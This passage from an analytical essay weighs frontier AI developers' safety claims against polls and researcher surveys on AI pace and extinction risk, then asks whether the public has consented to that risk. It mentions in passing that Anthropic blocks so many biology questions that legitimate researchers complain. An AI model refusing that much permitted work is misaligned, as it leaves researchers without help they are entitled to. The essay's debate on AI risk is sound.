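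The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that Anthropic was behaving like a company that wanted to slow down. He cited its $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its weakened scaling policy, and its remark after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the investments were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, and that the policy needed flexibility. He conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better, but pointed to costly choices it had made, such as holding back Mythos, blocking so many biology questions that legitimate researchers complain, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

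Both lists are fair and describe the same strategy. Anthropic thinks it has far more influence at the frontier, so it spends heavily to stay there and then gives up some revenue for safety. The remark about second place is a problem because only one company can be first. If every careful developer believed it, they would all have to race each other.

### Slower, faster or better

The strongest evidence that careful companies improved the field is that others copied them. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. The same ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But companies can also copy weaker commitments, and a rival that drops a promise to pause can now cite Anthropic as a precedent.

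Decent evidence also suggests that these companies sped up the field. They discovered and published reasons to build larger models, added competitors, and, with Mythos, moved well ahead of the trend. They showed restraint mostly by delaying releases by months.

Nobody can calculate the net result of these effects, because nobody can observe the same years without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google might have built similar models a little later and published fewer safety tests, or it might have faced so little competition that it took much longer and was more careful. A supporter of Anthropic can point to laws that might not exist without its example, but a critic can answer that without Anthropic, the danger those laws address might not have arrived yet.

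Neither company's promise has been seriously tested, which makes it harder to trust either of them to stop at the last moment, as Alexander's Plan C requires. They might still stop, since Anthropic gave up part of a valuable lead in the same year that it dropped its promise.

Most of what outsiders know about this restraint also comes from the companies. Outsiders learn about a delayed release when a chief executive wants credit for it, but may never hear about a model that a company decided not to train or a warning that managers ignored. Evaluators inside the companies could record such decisions as they happened, if they were free to publish the records.

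## What researchers and the public say

AI companies make most of their decisions in private, but pollsters have often asked the public how it feels about the results. Polls can show whether people object to a risk, which matters if their lack of consent counts against exposing them to it. Surveys of researchers can show how far experts agree about the size of the risk. No survey can show whether imposing the risk is permissible, because a majority can be mistaken about that.

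### Too fast for most Americans

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

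Americans gave similar answers before the Hugging Face break-in. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% weren't sure. The two polls aren't exactly comparable, because hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, but the public was clearly uneasy before the summer's incidents.

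The wording of a survey question can make a large difference to the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July of that year, 72% of 1,001 voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Perhaps some people who think the pace is fine still choose "slower" when asked what they would prefer.

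Some poll questions also favour one answer. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid progress despite errors. This wording tied rapid progress to errors, which few people like. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full text of a more specific question, put to 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. They were not told of any experts who disagreed or anything that people would lose by pausing, and 67% were in favour.

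### Rivals and lost cures

Politicians often say that America can't slow AI development because of China, so it matters how people answer when a poll question mentions that competition. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters were offered a choice between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but a voter could do so while believing that America would stay ahead anyway.

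An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project is a better test because it asked the same people twice. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% of respondents wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points, though two-thirds still didn't choose that option. In the same poll, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, so support for slowing down doesn't imply confidence in a coordinated pause.

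The Future of Life Institute's slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describe a survey of 2,000 American adults that September and October, which asked about both rivals and lost benefits. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then said how developers should proceed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, 34% wanted it developed only once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe, and 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as quickly as possible.

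The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and it also told respondents that many researchers thought superhuman AI might come only months or weeks after expert-level AI. When the survey asked about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals, the cautious share was eight points lower, at 56%.

Most respondents saw reasons on both sides. Of all respondents, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, 59% said the same of competing with other countries, and 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. They rated each reason separately, so they did not have to say how much risk they would accept in exchange for a cure.

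People also tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them about. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. Both approaches therefore had majority support, so at least a few people must have supported both.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64%: AI is developing too fast | 8%: too slowly |
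| Verasight, summer 2025 | 67%: for a temporary pause | 16%: against |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77%: get AI right, even if slower | 23%: advance quickly despite errors |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80%: be careful, to manage risks | About 20%: move fast, to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64%: never build superhuman AI, or only once people can control it | 16%: build it normally or as fast as possible |

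A clear majority chooses caution in every row. The share choosing speed varies much more and is largest in the two polls that offered no middle answer.

The respondents in all five polls were Americans, who make up about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would endanger. Elsewhere, pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general. Axios cites a 2023 KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. The share who were confident that the government could regulate AI ranged from 45% in Britain to 86% in China. These answers are little help in judging whether people in those countries would accept a risk of extinction.

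### What researchers expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, the group that Katja Grace leads. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one.

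AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate among the 1,489 people who answered was now a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18%, because a minority gave very high figures. A quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

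These numbers are not very reliable. Researchers in the same survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, their even-odds date was 2098. The two questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 56-year gap.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this problem well for the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. That survey's invitation didn't mention risk, and researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. The newer survey probably includes too few people from frontier developers, which publish less than they used to, and its answers predate the incidents of 2026.

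In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how unsure they are. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and only 3% named existential risk. Asked about AI overall, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

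AI Impacts in turn criticises this survey for its 4% response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are about 4% of those invited.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because someone can think a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about other problems. Still, it is odd for someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction to worry more about fake news. Some researchers probably have a distant date in mind, and others may write 10% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

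These estimates are rough, but they are still relevant to the revised P1, which requires the combined risk to be very low. An outsider who trusted every researcher in the AI Impacts survey equally would put the risk at the average of their estimates, 18%. A developer that thinks its systems add almost nothing to that risk needs to show why so many researchers in its field should not worry about those systems.

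There is much less evidence about how fast researchers want AI to advance. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, and Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the survey doesn't establish that a majority of researchers want to slow or stop development. Nearly half of those surveyed expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, which is compatible with wanting slower development.

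Views also seem to differ between companies and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. A survey that mostly reaches academics may therefore understate how worried company researchers are.

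### Three numbers from insiders

In autumn 2026, three people who have worked at frontier developers published their own estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his the day after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The other two are Marcus Williams, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the limited stop. Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at AISI. The table lists their figures alongside the survey's.

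| Source | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | No deadline |
| AI Impacts survey | Median 10% | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | No deadline |

Williams's number is the most alarming and the easiest to misread. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that he gave it when someone asked for a percentage, and that he thought regulation and a slowdown were still quite possible. If he put the chance of regulation and a slowdown at 50%, and thought they would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%.

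Irving's 50% is closer to an admission that he doesn't know. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes him as saying that he had long put the risk between 10% and 90%, then decided it was honest to take the middle. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving says he isn't claiming precision, and argues for a pause because he doesn't expect the main disagreements to be settled in time. Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he considered the risk from existing models low.

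Three volunteered estimates cannot be treated as a survey, because nobody knows how many colleagues had different estimates but kept quiet. Suppose 900 researchers at a company put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 50%, an average of about 6%. If ten of the worried researchers and five of the others honestly post their estimates, the public sees an average of about 34%.

Self-selection can have an effect of this size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at 50.5% on average before it began, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Bias could also lower estimates inside companies, since employees with valuable shares have a reason not to alarm anyone.

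The insiders' estimates are better evidence of what insiders believe than of how large the danger is. They show that some people who know these systems well, and who could have stayed silent, think the danger is grave. Even a developer that disputes their figures can't truthfully tell the public that only outsiders are worried.

### Whether the public has refused

People can think AI is developing too fast and still accept exposure to its risks, just as someone can think the cars on her street go too fast and still want the road open.

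The Future of Life Institute's question comes closer to measuring consent. The 30% who would never allow superhuman AI are refusing, and the 34% who want it only after it is confirmed to be safe are consenting on a condition much like the revised P1. Only 16% are content for companies to carry on as usual or go faster, so developers can't plausibly claim that Americans have agreed to the risk.

An answer to a pollster is a weak form of refusal because respondents give up nothing by being cautious. They might answer differently if they learned that waiting would deny a sick relative a cure, or that the risk was one in a million. A majority also can't consent on everyone's behalf. Accountable institutions would be better placed to decide, but 39% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

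Defenders of the companies could point instead to how many people use chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they did, up from 33% in 2024, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Since 63% of the same sample thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 12% of adults must have held that view and used chatbots. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports similarly mixed views in a 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. More than half thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

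People can use AI and oppose building more capable systems without hypocrisy. Someone who uses a chatbot accepts that it may give her bad advice, but she doesn't consent to the risk from the next model, just as an airline's passengers don't agree to let it test an experimental engine over their town. Giving up the chatbot wouldn't protect her from that risk. Her use of it also can't count as consent from people who don't use AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of adults surveyed in November 2025 said they never used AI in their everyday lives.

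Widespread use of AI shows that people value the systems they already have, which supports developers' argument that the public gets something in exchange for the risk. To claim that the public also consents, developers would have to ask for that consent properly. They could tell a few hundred randomly chosen people how large they think the risk is, what more capable AI might bring and what would be lost by waiting, let critics reply, and promise to abide by their decision. This would still leave out everyone in countries that held no such vote.
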